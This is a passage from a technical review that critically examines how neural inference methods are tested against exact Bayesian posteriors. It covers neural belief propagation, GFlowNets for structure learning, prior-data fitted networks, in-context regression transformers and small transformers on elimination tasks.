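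The other families had no such convenient reference. For binary models with three-way interactions, Fei and Pitkow stopped at 15 variables because enumeration became impractical. For continuous models with three-way interactions, exact marginals were unavailable even at 10 variables, so they used long sampling runs. They redrew the parameters of each training model until the sampler appeared to have converged. At 20 variables, they also halved the interaction strength to get convergence. Even so, the share of variance the network explained fell from 0.816 at 10 variables to 0.654 at 20. Because the larger problems had weaker interactions than the training problems, this result doesn't measure how the network would do on larger problems with interactions of the original strength.

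Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested approximate inference on far larger graphs in *In-Context Graphical Inference*. They trained a transformer to imitate variable elimination. At each step it removes one variable and predicts the table that exact elimination would have produced. It stores the table as a chain of small matrices whose product gives any entry, so storage no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables in the table.

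Cheng and colleagues' hardest tests use the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of binary variables has a random coupling. A parameter β scales the couplings. When β is high, many couplings conflict and the posterior has many separate peaks. They trained on models with 50 to 200 variables and β up to 1.5, and tested on models with 500 and 1,000 variables and β of 2 and 3. They also retrained the network of Yoon and colleagues and a 2020 design called Belief Propagation Neural Networks (BPNN). The table gives the average error per variable as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance.

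| Variables | β | Loopy belief propagation | Yoon and colleagues, retrained | BPNN | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (training range) | 1.0 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 200 (training range) | 1.5 | did not converge | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 2.0 | did not converge | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | did not converge | 0.215 | 0.185 | 0.080 |

The new method has the lowest error in every row, but its error rises about sevenfold from the first row to the last. Size and β increase together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributes to the rise, which is unfortunate given the 1999 results.

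The reference posteriors on the larger graphs came from parallel tempering, a sampling method in which copies of the model at different values of β exchange states. Each run used 32 copies and five million sweeps. Cheng and colleagues report using the junction tree algorithm for up to 100 variables, but this is hard to believe because, when every variable is connected to every other, a junction tree for 100 variables needs a table with at least 2^99 entries. Even 50 variables would far exceed their machine's 256 gigabytes of memory. The reference at those sizes probably came from sampling too.

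If so, every error in the table is measured against an estimate and includes the sampler's own error. That error is likely to be largest at high β, where a sampler can easily miss some of the peaks. The training answers for the larger graphs came from the same kind of sampler, so reproducing a bias shared by the training and test answers would look like accuracy.

In a third of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick instances, no external field favours either value, so flipping all the variables at once leaves the probability unchanged. The exact marginal of every variable is therefore 1/2, whatever the number of variables and whatever β. The main results average over these instances and the rest. Reporting these instances separately would provide a partial check without extra computation, showing how far the sampler and the network each depart from a known answer at 1,000 variables.

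## Generative flow networks on every graph of five variables

In the tests so far, the evaluators knew the Bayesian network and asked for the probabilities of its variables. A biologist who has measured eleven proteins in hundreds of cells instead has the values of the variables and wants to know which proteins depend directly on which others, so her hypotheses are graphs. There are far too many graphs on eleven variables to list, but a computer can list every graph on five and compute the exact posterior. Researchers, most of them at the Mila institute in Montreal, have used these exact posteriors to test generative flow networks (GFlowNets), neural networks that learn to sample graphs in proportion to their posterior probability.

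### Graphs as hypotheses

The hypotheses here are all the directed acyclic graphs on the given variables. To compute the exact posterior by enumeration, the evaluator needs the prior P(G) and the likelihood P(D | G) of the data D for every graph G. A graph doesn't fix the model's parameters, so the likelihood is an average over all the values they might take. For most models nobody can compute this average exactly. The exact tests therefore use linear-Gaussian networks, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. These models are conjugate, so the average has a closed formula, called the BGe score.

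A recurrence found by the mathematician Robert Robinson gives the number of graphs, a(n), on n labelled variables:

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) C(n, k) 2^(k(n−k)) a(n−k), for k from 1 to n, with a(0) = 1.

The factor C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k variables that have no parents, each of which may or may not have an edge to each of the other n − k. The alternating signs correct for double counting. For three variables the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25. There are 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and 3,781,503 on six.

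Enumeration takes little computation because the logarithm of prior times likelihood is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents. With five variables, each has 16 possible sets of parents, so there are only 80 different terms. The evaluator adds five of them for each graph, exponentiates the sum, and divides by the total over all 29,281 graphs. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, call this feasible for at most five variables. That seems too cautious, since six variables need only 192 terms and 3.8 million short sums. Ten variables have about 4 × 10^18 graphs, which is too many to list.

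### Building a graph one edge at a time

A GFlowNet avoids the list by constructing graphs step by step:

1. Start with all the variables and no edges.
2. Feed the current graph to the neural network, which outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each edge it could add. Set the probability to zero for edges that are already there or would create a cycle.
3. Draw one of these actions at random. If it is "stop", the current graph is the sample. Otherwise add the edge and return to step 2.

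A generative flow network builds each graph from scratch, so successive samples are independent. The older approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves from one graph to a neighbouring one and can take a very long time to get from one group of probable graphs to another.

Training should make the probability of finishing at a graph proportional to its reward, R(G) = P(G) P(D | G). This is difficult because the same graph can be built in many ways. A graph with four edges can be built by adding them in 24 different orders, and the probability of finishing at it is the sum of the probabilities of those orders.

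Suppose the prior allows only two edges, from A to B and from C to D, and the data favour neither edge. The four possible graphs then have equal rewards, so each has posterior probability 1/4. If the network chose uniformly among the available actions, it would finish with no edges in 1/3 of cases, with each single edge in 1/6, and with both edges in 1/3. The correct network stops immediately with probability 1/4 and adds each edge with probability 3/8. After one edge, it stops with probability 2/3 and adds the other with probability 1/3. It then finishes with both edges in 2 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4 of cases, which matches the posterior.

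Deleu and colleagues train the network to satisfy a condition called detailed balance. For every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more edge, it requires

R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P(stop | G) = R(G) P(G′ | G) P(stop | G′).

Here P(G′ | G) is the probability of adding the edge. P_B(G | G′) is the probability of returning to G by removing a random edge from G′, so it is 1/2 if G′ has two edges. In the example, adding the second edge gives 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 on the left and 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on the right.

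If the condition holds everywhere, the network samples from the exact posterior. To see this, write F(G) for R(G)/P(stop | G). Dividing the condition by both stopping probabilities gives

F(G) P(G′ | G) = F(G′) P_B(G | G′).

Summing over every G from which one added edge leads to G′ turns the right-hand side into F(G′), because the removal probabilities sum to 1. The probability that the construction passes through G′ satisfies the same recursion, so F is proportional to that probability. The probability of finishing at G is the probability of passing through G times P(stop | G), so it is proportional to F(G) P(stop | G) = R(G).

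The condition contains only the ratio of two rewards, so the sum over all graphs cancels and does not have to be computed. Adding an edge changes the parents of just one variable, so computing the ratio takes only two of the 80 terms. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the condition's two sides. Deleu and colleagues collect pairs of graphs by running the network with some random moves mixed in, store the pairs, and train on random batches of them.

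The proof requires the condition to hold exactly for every pair, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately, on the pairs encountered during training. The proof does not bound the resulting error in the posterior.

### Agreement with the exact posterior

Deleu and colleagues generated 20 random linear-Gaussian networks with five variables and drew 100 observations from each. For each dataset, they compared the GFlowNet with the exact posterior on three features of every pair of variables: whether there is an edge from one to the other, whether there is a directed path, and whether one is in the other's Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The estimated probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for all three features. But, as with the scatterplots of belief propagation in 1999, the correlation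 could be high even if the estimated probabilities were all somewhat too extreme.

*GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) compared the distributions over whole graphs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the KL divergences of two distributions from their average. It is symmetric and has a maximum of about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The paper also computed the GFlowNet's distribution exactly, by starting with probability 1 at the empty graph and passing it along every possible edge addition, so the results contain no sampling noise. For each number of variables, it used 20 random seeds with 100 observations each, a sample size chosen so that the posteriors would have many separate peaks.

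They compared five ways of training. Trajectory balance applies to a whole construction at once and requires

Z × P(sequence of additions) = R(G) × P(the same sequence in reverse),

where Z is a learned estimate of the denominator in Bayes' rule. Reverse KL is the usual objective in variational inference, the general practice of fitting a simpler distribution to a posterior. "On-policy" training uses only graphs that the current network builds, while "off-policy" training also uses others.

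| Training | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance, off-policy | 0.0000053 | 0.000021 | 0.00047 |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.00000037 | 0.0000094 | 0.00054 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The results in the top two rows are very good. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each distribution and their average shows that the total variation distance is at most the square root of twice the divergence in nats. At five variables this bound is about 0.03, so the probability of any edge, path or set of graphs is wrong by at most about three percentage points, on average over the seeds.

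On-policy trajectory balance has the same guarantee at its optimum, but at five variables its divergence is about 500 times that of the off-policy version, and its total variation distance must be at least 0.28. A network that trains only on the graphs it already builds gets no signal from probable graphs it never reaches. Off-policy reverse KL fails because it has to reweight each sample to correct for the distribution the sample came from, and the weights vary so much that training becomes unstable.

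The error of the two good methods also rises quickly. From four variables to five, the divergence increased 23-fold with detailed balance and 58-fold with off-policy trajectory balance, while the number of graphs increased 54-fold. If the divergence grew by the same factors again, it would be between 0.01 and 0.03 at six variables, but two increases are too few to establish a trend. The obvious next step would be an exact test on six variables, which neither this paper nor the related ones from 2022 and 2023 report.

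The five-variable tests are also a weak test of whether a network can generalise to graphs it hasn't trained on. Whitammer and colleagues trained on batches of 256 graphs, so 115 batches contain as many graphs as exist on five variables. A network can therefore train on most of the probable graphs many times, which makes the posterior easier to fit. On 20 variables it trains on only a minute fraction of them and has to generalise to the rest.

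### Weights as well as graphs

Making predictions from a graph requires knowing the weights on its edges. Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues (2023) extended the method to continuous quantities in *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks*. Their GFlowNet first builds the graph, then draws all its weights from a normal distribution whose means and variances come from a neural network. They again used linear-Gaussian networks with 100 observations. The table gives the root mean square error of the feature probabilities for the GFlowNet and two variational methods, DiBS and BCD Nets. BCD Nets doesn't work on fewer than four variables.

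| Feature and method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, GFlowNet | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Paths, GFlowNet | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Markov blankets, GFlowNet | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Edges, DiBS | 0.328 | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| Edges, BCD Nets | – | 0.213 | 0.261 |

The error in edge probabilities rises by only a fifth from three variables to five, while the error in path probabilities rises sixfold. Someone who looked only at edges would conclude that the number of variables has little effect on the error.

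*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar system, JSP-GFN, on 20 datasets with five variables. Its edge probabilities had a root mean square error of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones. The errors of seven other methods ranged from 0.215 to 0.357. Two of these were MCMC samplers, whose correlations with the exact probabilities were only 0.07 and 0.03. MCMC approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, so these two samplers had clearly not converged. The comparison shows that they did badly in this set-up, where they had to change the number of weights whenever they changed the graph, but it is poor evidence about MCMC on five variables in general.

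For the weights, both papers computed the average negative log-probability of the sampled values under the exact posterior, counting lower scores as better. At five variables, the GFlowNet of Lahlou and colleagues scored −5.17, against 263 for BCD Nets and 2,120 for DiBS. A low score rules out wildly wrong weights, but it doesn't show that the weights have the right spread. Suppose the exact posterior of a single weight is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. Correct samples score −0.88 on average. Samples that all sit exactly at the peak score better, at −1.38, although they express no uncertainty. Samples with twice the correct standard deviation score 0.62. The measure is lowest when every sample sits at the peak, so the 2023 paper on JSP-GFN is wrong to state that correct sampling minimises it.

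The measure also barely distinguishes two versions of JSP-GFN that should differ. When two parents of a variable are correlated, the data often constrain some combination of their weights more tightly than each weight separately. Only one version can represent this, because the other draws the weights independently given the graph. The version with independent weights scored −4.91 and the other scored −5.00, with confidence intervals of about 0.5 either way. Since the exact posterior over the weights is known here, the evaluators could have compared the variances and correlations directly.

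### What matching edge probabilities can hide

Edge probabilities are marginals, so they can all be right while the joint distribution is wrong, as with burglary and earthquake. In the two-edge example, each of the four graphs has posterior probability 1/4. A system that returns the empty graph half of the time and the graph with both edges the other half gives each edge probability 1/2, as in the posterior. The path and Markov blanket probabilities are also right, because the two edges share no variable. But the system never returns the two graphs with exactly one edge, which together have half of the posterior probability. The total variation distance is 0.5, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 nats, and the KL divergence with the exact posterior first is infinite.

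For five variables, the results of Whitammer and colleagues rule out an error of this size for their two best training methods. Neither Lahlou and colleagues nor the JSP-GFN paper reports a divergence over whole graphs, so their results show that the features are accurate but don't rule out a badly wrong joint distribution. Such an error would be surprising, given how closely related the systems are.

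A network can have a small divergence over whole graphs and still miss improbable ones, as in the earlier example of the rare accident. If a network never returned a set of graphs with a combined posterior probability of 0.0013 but was otherwise perfect, its Jensen–Shannon divergence would be about 0.00045 nats, roughly the figure for detailed balance at five variables.

### Larger graphs, where the measures change

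On larger graphs the researchers could no longer compute a divergence over whole graphs. Deleu and colleagues used three other measures in 2022, on simulated networks with 20 and 50 variables:

- the expected structural Hamming distance, which is the average number of edges one must add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one;
- the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher estimated probability than a randomly chosen absent one;
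- the likelihood of new data.

The GFlowNet was competitive with the alternatives at 20 variables. Its results varied more at 50 variables, which Deleu and colleagues attribute partly to the network not closely satisfying the balance condition.

None of these measures is a distance to the exact posterior. With 100 observations, that posterior is usually spread over many graphs besides the true one. Suppose an edge has posterior probability 0.2. A sample from the exact posterior is then wrong about the edge with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a system that always leaves it out is wrong with probability 0.2. The expected Hamming distance is therefore lower for systems that omit such uncertain edges than for the exact posterior.

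This happened on the real data in the same paper, 853 measurements of 11 proteins. The reference graph, taken from earlier biological work, has 17 edges. BCD Nets had the lowest expected distance of seven methods, 18.1, against 22.9 for the GFlowNet. But the graphs from BCD Nets had only four edges on average, and 1,000 samples contained just two distinct graphs. An empty graph would have had a distance of 17, lower than all seven methods.

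The area under the ROC curve has a different weakness. It depends only on the order of the edge probabilities, so halving them all leaves it unchanged.

Likelihood on new data can't distinguish between graphs that make the same predictions. In a linear-Gaussian network with two variables, an edge from A to B and an edge from B to A can describe exactly the same distributions, and the exact posterior gives them equal probability. A system that always chose one direction would predict new data equally well, even though its total variation distance from the posterior could be as high as 0.5. The JSP-GFN paper prefers this measure to distance from the true graph because it reflects performance on prediction, which is a fair reason if prediction is the goal. But the measure averages the log-likelihood over individual samples, so a system scores best by returning the single best-predicting graph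 and weights every time, which makes it the wrong test of uncertainty about the graph. The paper also compares the system's log-probabilities with the log-rewards on the graphs it samples, which doesn't require enumerating every graph.

Well beyond five variables, dynamic programming can still compute exact edge probabilities without listing the graphs, though it doesn't give the distribution over whole graphs. Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy did this in 2007 for a larger set of protein data, with 5,400 measurements under nine experimental conditions. Their exact posterior had an area under the ROC curve of 0.816. Deleu and colleagues report 0.700 for their GFlowNet on the same 11 proteins, and 0.665 for MCMC. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two studies in the prior or in the treatment of the experiments. If those differences don't explain it, the gap indicates that the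 approximate edge probabilities are much further from the exact ones than at five variables. A direct comparison of the edge probabilities would have measured how far.

The amount of data also differs from that in the small exact comparisons, which all used 100 observations. Deleu and colleagues found that GFlowNets become harder to train as the dataset grows, because the posterior becomes sharply peaked and adding one edge can greatly change the reward. Enumerating the graphs on five variables takes no longer with 10,000 observations, since the data enter only through the 80 terms, so the researchers could have measured this weakness exactly.

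## Networks trained on regression with a known prior

In regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, evaluators can compute the exact answer for datasets with thousands of observations. They can also vary the number of observations, the number of inputs and the prior separately. Most of the networks tested are transformers, which take a whole dataset as input and predict the output at a new point. One experiment also raised the question of which prior to use for the "exact" posterior.

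### From one unknown number to an unknown function

Suppose the unknown is a single number θ with prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation equals θ plus noise of variance 1, and three observations average 1. The prior and the three observations each contribute a precision of 1, so the posterior has precision 4 and variance 0.25. Its mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the data, (1 × 0 + 3 × 1)/4 = 0.75. The posterior predictive for a fourth observation is N(0.75, 1.25), because that observation's noise adds 1 to the variance.

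Linear regression, which Agarwal and colleagues also use, replaces θ with a vector of weights. Let the rows of a matrix X be the inputs, let y be the vector of outputs and σ² the noise variance, and give each weight the prior N(0, 1). The posterior is normal with

covariance S = (I + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ and mean m = S Xᵀy/σ².

If X is a column of three ones, this again gives 0.25 and 0.75. The prediction at a new input x has mean xᵀm and variance xᵀSx + σ².

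A Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions. Its kernel κ(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The common RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for inputs much further apart than the length scale ℓ. Let G contain the kernel values between the observed inputs, and let k contain those between the observed inputs and the new one. The prediction is then normal with

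mean kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

For example, suppose ℓ is 0.6, there is almost no noise, and the only observation is y = 1 at a distance of 0.6. Then k is e^(−0.5) = 0.607, so the prediction has mean 0.607 and variance 1 − 0.607² = 0.632. Far from the observation, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to 1. These formulas require settings such as ℓ to be fixed.

### Prior-data fitted networks

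Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, which learn to output the posterior predictive from simulated datasets. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a function from the prior and generate a dataset from it.
2. Give the transformer some of the points in full, and only the inputs of the others.
3. Adjust the network to reduce its log loss on the hidden outputs.

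After training, the network handles a new dataset in a single pass without changing its weights. This is called amortised inference, in which one long training run makes every later inference fast. The method only requires that we can simulate data from the prior. However, *Position* (2025), which advocates these networks, makes clear that each training run fits one particular prior.

The training loss is a log loss, so it equals the network's average KL divergence from the exact predictive distribution plus a constant. The average weights each dataset by how often the prior generates it, so a network whose loss is slightly above the minimum can still be badly wrong on rare datasets.

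Müller and colleagues tested their network on Gaussian processes with a length scale of 0.6 and almost no noise, for which the exact predictive distribution can be computed. With one input variable, they found the network's means and 95% intervals "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact ones. With five input variables and up to 2,000 observations, the network's log loss was very close to that of the exact predictive distribution, and became closer as the number of training datasets grew.

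Müller and colleagues showed this closeness in graphs, which limits the precision of the comparison. Each average came from 1,000 datasets with one held-out point each. The log loss of a normal prediction has a standard deviation of at least 0.7 nats across outcomes, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02 nats. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats would allow a total variation distance of 0.1. They had both distributions for every dataset, so they could have computed the divergence directly and avoided most of this noise.

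They then made the kernel's settings random too, so the predictive no longer has a closed form. The constant in the loss is now unknown but the same for every method, so the loss can still rank methods but can't measure their distance from the exact predictive. The network had a lower loss than two standard methods, fitting a single best setting and MCMC sampling. It was over 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second.

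### Datasets unlike those in training

Users often want to run these networks on datasets larger than any in training. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give one reason why this can fail. They constructed a transformer in which each attention layer performs one step of an iterative solver for the Gaussian process formulas. For the single unknown θ, a step replaces the current estimate u with

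u + η[Σ(yᵢ − u) − u],

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and three observations averaging 1, the estimates are 0.3, 0.48, 0.588 and so on, approaching 0.75. With 30 observations averaging 1, the exact answer is 30/31 = 0.97, but the estimates are 3, −3.3, 9.93 and so on, growing without limit. The largest safe step is roughly proportional to 1/n for n observations. A step size tuned to one range of dataset sizes can therefore diverge on much larger datasets, and it converges too slowly on much smaller ones.

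Kang and colleagues trained 32-layer networks on datasets of 64 to 128 observations and tested them on datasets of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the total variation distance from the exact predictive distribution remained stable when the networks divided the attention weights by their sum, as ordinary transformers do, but rose sharply when they did not.

Normalisation did not fully remove the effect of dataset size. In tests with up to 1,024 observations, deeper networks and wider training ranges gave better results, but at any fixed depth and range the error grew with dataset size. Kang and colleagues caution that their construction doesn't show that ordinary training finds such a solver. Their trained networks also had much of the solver's structure built in, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about standard transformers.

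On house prices in Sacramento, a prior-data fitted network agreed closely with a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby observations, where predictions depend most on the prior. Changing the number of input variables can be a more basic obstacle. According to *α-PFN* (2026), the original architecture runs only on numbers of inputs it saw in training.

Some networks output the posterior over a model's parameters instead of predictions. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained a separate transformer for each statistical model and tested the transformers on 50 simulated and 17 real datasets. The reference posterior was the analytical solution where one existed, and a long-established MCMC method otherwise. The main measure was the score of a classifier trained to tell the network's samples from the reference samples,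 where 0.5 means it did no better than chance and 1 means it separated them perfectly. The table gives average scores for the transformer and for the best of several variational methods.

| Type of model | Transformer, simulated data | Best variational, simulated data | Transformer, real data | Best variational, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear models | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
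| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The transformer has the best score in every comparison, but several of its scores are far from 0.5. The score is an area under the ROC curve, which puts a lower limit on the total variation distance. For the simulated data, the average distance from the reference must be at least about 0.17 for the generalised linear models, 0.07 for factor analysis and 0.41 for the mixtures. Only some of the generalised linear models had an analytical solution, and the averages mix these with the rest, so they don't measure how close the transformer came to exact posteriors.

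The transformer did much worse on real data than on simulated data in factor analysis, though not in the generalised linear models. When Reuter and colleagues deliberately shifted the test data away from the training distribution, accuracy held up under small shifts and fell increasingly under larger ones. In generalised linear models with 20 and 50 unknowns, the transformer was no better than the other methods, although Reuter and colleagues suspect that their measures stop detecting differences in so many dimensions.

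### A finite set of training tasks

Müller and colleagues drew a new function for every training dataset. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead limited the number of functions by drawing only M weight vectors, or "tasks", of eight numbers each from N(0, I). Every training dataset used one of these vectors, with new inputs and noise. A dataset had up to 16 observations, with noise variance 0.25. The transformer output a single number for each prediction, so the researchers compared it with the mean of the exact predictive distribution and did not test the transformer's uncertainty.

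Two exact answers are available. If the prior gives probability 1/M to each training vector, the posterior weight of the vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ is proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀxⱼ)²/2σ²),

and the best prediction uses the average of the M vectors with these weights. If the prior is N(0, I), the best prediction comes from ridge regression, whose weight vector (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy is the posterior mean m given earlier.

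The two can differ greatly. If the only training tasks were θ = −1 and θ = 2, the three observations averaging 1 with noise variance 1 would be e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as probable under θ = 2 as under θ = −1. The posterior would therefore give θ = 2 a probability of 0.989, and the posterior mean would be 1.97, compared with 0.75 under the prior N(0, 1).

The predictor for the finite prior has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that minimised the loss would match it. The transformer matched it when trained on up to about 64 tasks, and was nearly optimal on those tasks but poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression and became much better on new tasks than the finite-prior predictor's.

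To locate the switch, Raventós and colleagues trained on two and four times as much data from the same tasks. With 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge regression. With 2^15 (32,768) tasks, it moved them closer to ridge regression, even though the finite prior's predictor has a lower training loss. The threshold is therefore between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, while for a smaller transformer it was between 2^11 and 2^12. When the weight vectors had 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the threshold was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16, a modest increase given how fast the space of possible vectors grows.

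The threshold may exist because the network had not trained for long enough, but at 32,768 tasks even the shortest run contained about 3,900 datasets per task. Raventós and colleagues also trained the smaller transformer four times as long, for two million steps, and its threshold did not move. With few tasks, its predictions first approached those of ridge regression, then turned back towards those implied by the finite prior. This reversal came later as the number of tasks grew. With more than about 1,000 tasks, it did not occur within two million steps, although the trend from fewer tasks implied that it should. It could still occur much later in training.

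Limited memory is another possible explanation. The finite prior's predictor has to store eight numbers per task, while ridge regression stores none. The larger transformer has about 1.6 million weights by the usual count and the smaller one about 200,000, and their thresholds differ by the same factor of eight. But making the larger transformer wider did not raise its threshold. Raventós and colleagues also tested a predictor that stores each task only approximately, with the amount of blur chosen to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better.

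Penalising large network weights lowered the threshold, which led Raventós and colleagues to suggest that ordinary training regularises networks in a similar way without a penalty. They also found that networks trained on many tasks ended up in the same low-loss region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, while high-loss barriers separated that network from those trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks. These findings suggest that the training path matters, but they don't explain why the threshold falls where it does.

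### Which prior defines the exact answer

The study's title calls the transformer's behaviour "non-Bayesian", which is true relative to the M training tasks, but its predictions are nearly exact relative to the Gaussian prior from which the researchers drew those tasks. Above the threshold, an evaluator who compared the network only with ridge regression would report a very small error, while one who compared it only with the finite prior's posterior would report that it was not optimal. Both would be right, so a claim that a network matches "the exact posterior" is incomplete without the prior.

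The choice of test questions also affects how well the two priors can be told apart. In the example with training tasks −1 and 2, if 100 observations average 2, the posterior mean is 2.00 under the finite prior and 1.98 under N(0, 1), so a network that answers 1.99 fits both about equally well. Short datasets and new tasks separate the priors much better, as in the earlier case where the posterior means were 1.97 and 0.75.

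A smaller error relative to the training distribution is not always desirable. Above the threshold, the transformer predicted new tasks well because it departed from the exact posterior for its training tasks. The finite prior is preferable if only the training tasks will appear, but the Gaussian prior is preferable if new ones are expected.

Prior-data fitted networks mostly avoid the ambiguity, because they train on data freshly simulated from the intended prior. The problem is harder for language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks, and without that division nobody can write down the corresponding finite prior.

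### From a closed form to cases without one

Papers on new inference methods often start with a conjugate example before moving to problems with no exact solution. Feng and Huan (2026), in *Amortized Variational Inference for Joint Posterior and Predictive Distributions*, do this with networks that output both a posterior and a predictive distribution. Their first example has an unknown θ with prior N(0, 1), an observation y = 2θ plus noise of variance 0.0001, and a quantity to predict, z = 3θ plus noise of variance 0.001. If y = 2, the exact posterior has mean 1.00 and variance 0.000025, and the exact predictive has mean 3.00 and variance 9 × 0.000025 + 0.001 = 0.001225. The KL divergence between the network's predictive and the exact one was close to zero for every y they tested.

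However, the example is an easy test. To make training feasible, Feng and Huan replace the KL divergence for the predictive with an upper bound. In this example, the bound alone is lowest at a variance of 0.001, because it leaves out the spread from uncertainty about θ. They also add a loss term that compares means and variances. But the observation is so precise that ignoring the uncertainty about θ would add an error of only 0.01 nats. A noisier observation would have tested this part of the method much harder.

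The next experiments used linear models with 5 to 20 unknowns, which still have closed-form solutions. The comparison method approximates the posterior, then simulates predictions from it.

| Unknowns | KL divergence, new method | KL divergence, two-stage method | Error in mean, new method | Error in variance, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.693 | 3.852 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.912 | 3.895 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
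| 15 | 5.445 | 11.294 | 8.1% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 8.158 | 30.956 | 12.5% | 15.8% |

Feng and Huan emphasise that the new method is more accurate than the old one at every size, but the new method's divergence still rises almost twelvefold from 5 unknowns to 20. The percentage errors look small next to the divergences because the exact predictive distributions are so narrow. In the one-dimensional example, an error of 1.5% in a mean of 3 is 0.045, which is more than one standard deviation and would by itself add 0.83 nats to the divergence.

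When there was no closed form, Feng and Huan compared their method's predictions with predictions computed from MCMC samples. In one such case, y = 0.2θ² + 0.1 and z = e^θ + 0.2, each plus a little noise. With the same prior as before, an observation of y = 0.9 makes values of θ near 2 and near −2 equally probable, so z is probably either around 7 or around 0.3. The network can output only a single normal distribution for z, which cannot represent two separate peaks. Linear-Gaussian tests cannot reveal this limitation because their exact posteriors always have a single peak. The new method still had a much smaller divergence from the MCMC reference than the two-stage method.

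The final case predicts stresses in a loaded panel from measured displacements, using a finite-element model, a standard engineering simulation. Training took 31 hours. Each prediction then took 0.2 seconds, compared with 282 seconds for the reference method. The new method's results were again closer to the reference than the two-stage method's were, but the reference was an estimate from 10,000 MCMC samples.

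## Small transformers on elimination and hidden-state tasks

In linear regression, each observation usually shifts the posterior a little. Agarwal and colleagues also tested networks on a task where each observation eliminates hypotheses and on another where the unknown quantity keeps changing. They call such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", artificial settings in which the evaluator knows the exact posterior and the network cannot have memorised the answers. Most of their networks have about 2.7 million parameters and train only on the task.

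The study appeared in December 2025 and was still under revision in May 2026. According to its abstract, small transformers reproduce exact posteriors to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits. Some of the networks reached this accuracy, but several of the published figures contradict one another.

### Learning a posterior from single outcomes

The network is trained to predict a single outcome from a context, such as a few revealed pairs, and its prediction is scored by log loss (cross-entropy). The training data don't include posteriors, but the optimal prediction is still the posterior predictive, because outcomes occur with those frequencies among training sequences that share a context. With matchings of three items, for example, input 2 goes to output 1 in about half of the sequences that begin with input 1 going to output 2, and to output 3 in the rest. The network must give the same prediction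 for all of these sequences, and its average log loss is lowest when that prediction equals the frequencies.

A network could reach this optimum with three items by storing the frequencies for every context, but not with 20 items, which have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings. Training for 150,000 steps with 64 fresh sequences each covers fewer than ten million of them, and the chance that any of the 2,000 test matchings appeared in training is below one in 100 million. In the hidden-state task, every sequence comes from newly drawn matrices of real numbers, so no task repeats. This avoids the ambiguity that Raventós and colleagues found with a finite set of training tasks, where memorising the tasks could help a network. It does not rule out a shortcut that works for every sequence of a given task.

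### Eliminating outputs

The elimination task reveals the pairs of a random 20-item matching one at a time. Before the kth pair, the exact predictive distribution is uniform over the 20 − k + 1 unused outputs, so its entropy is

H(k) = log₂(20 − k + 1).

The first revealed pair lowers the entropy only from 4.32 to 4.25 bits. Going from three unused outputs to two lowers it by 0.58 bits, and going from two to one lowers it by one bit. Agarwal and colleagues write that the entropy shrinks by one bit with every revealed pair, which is true only of the last step.

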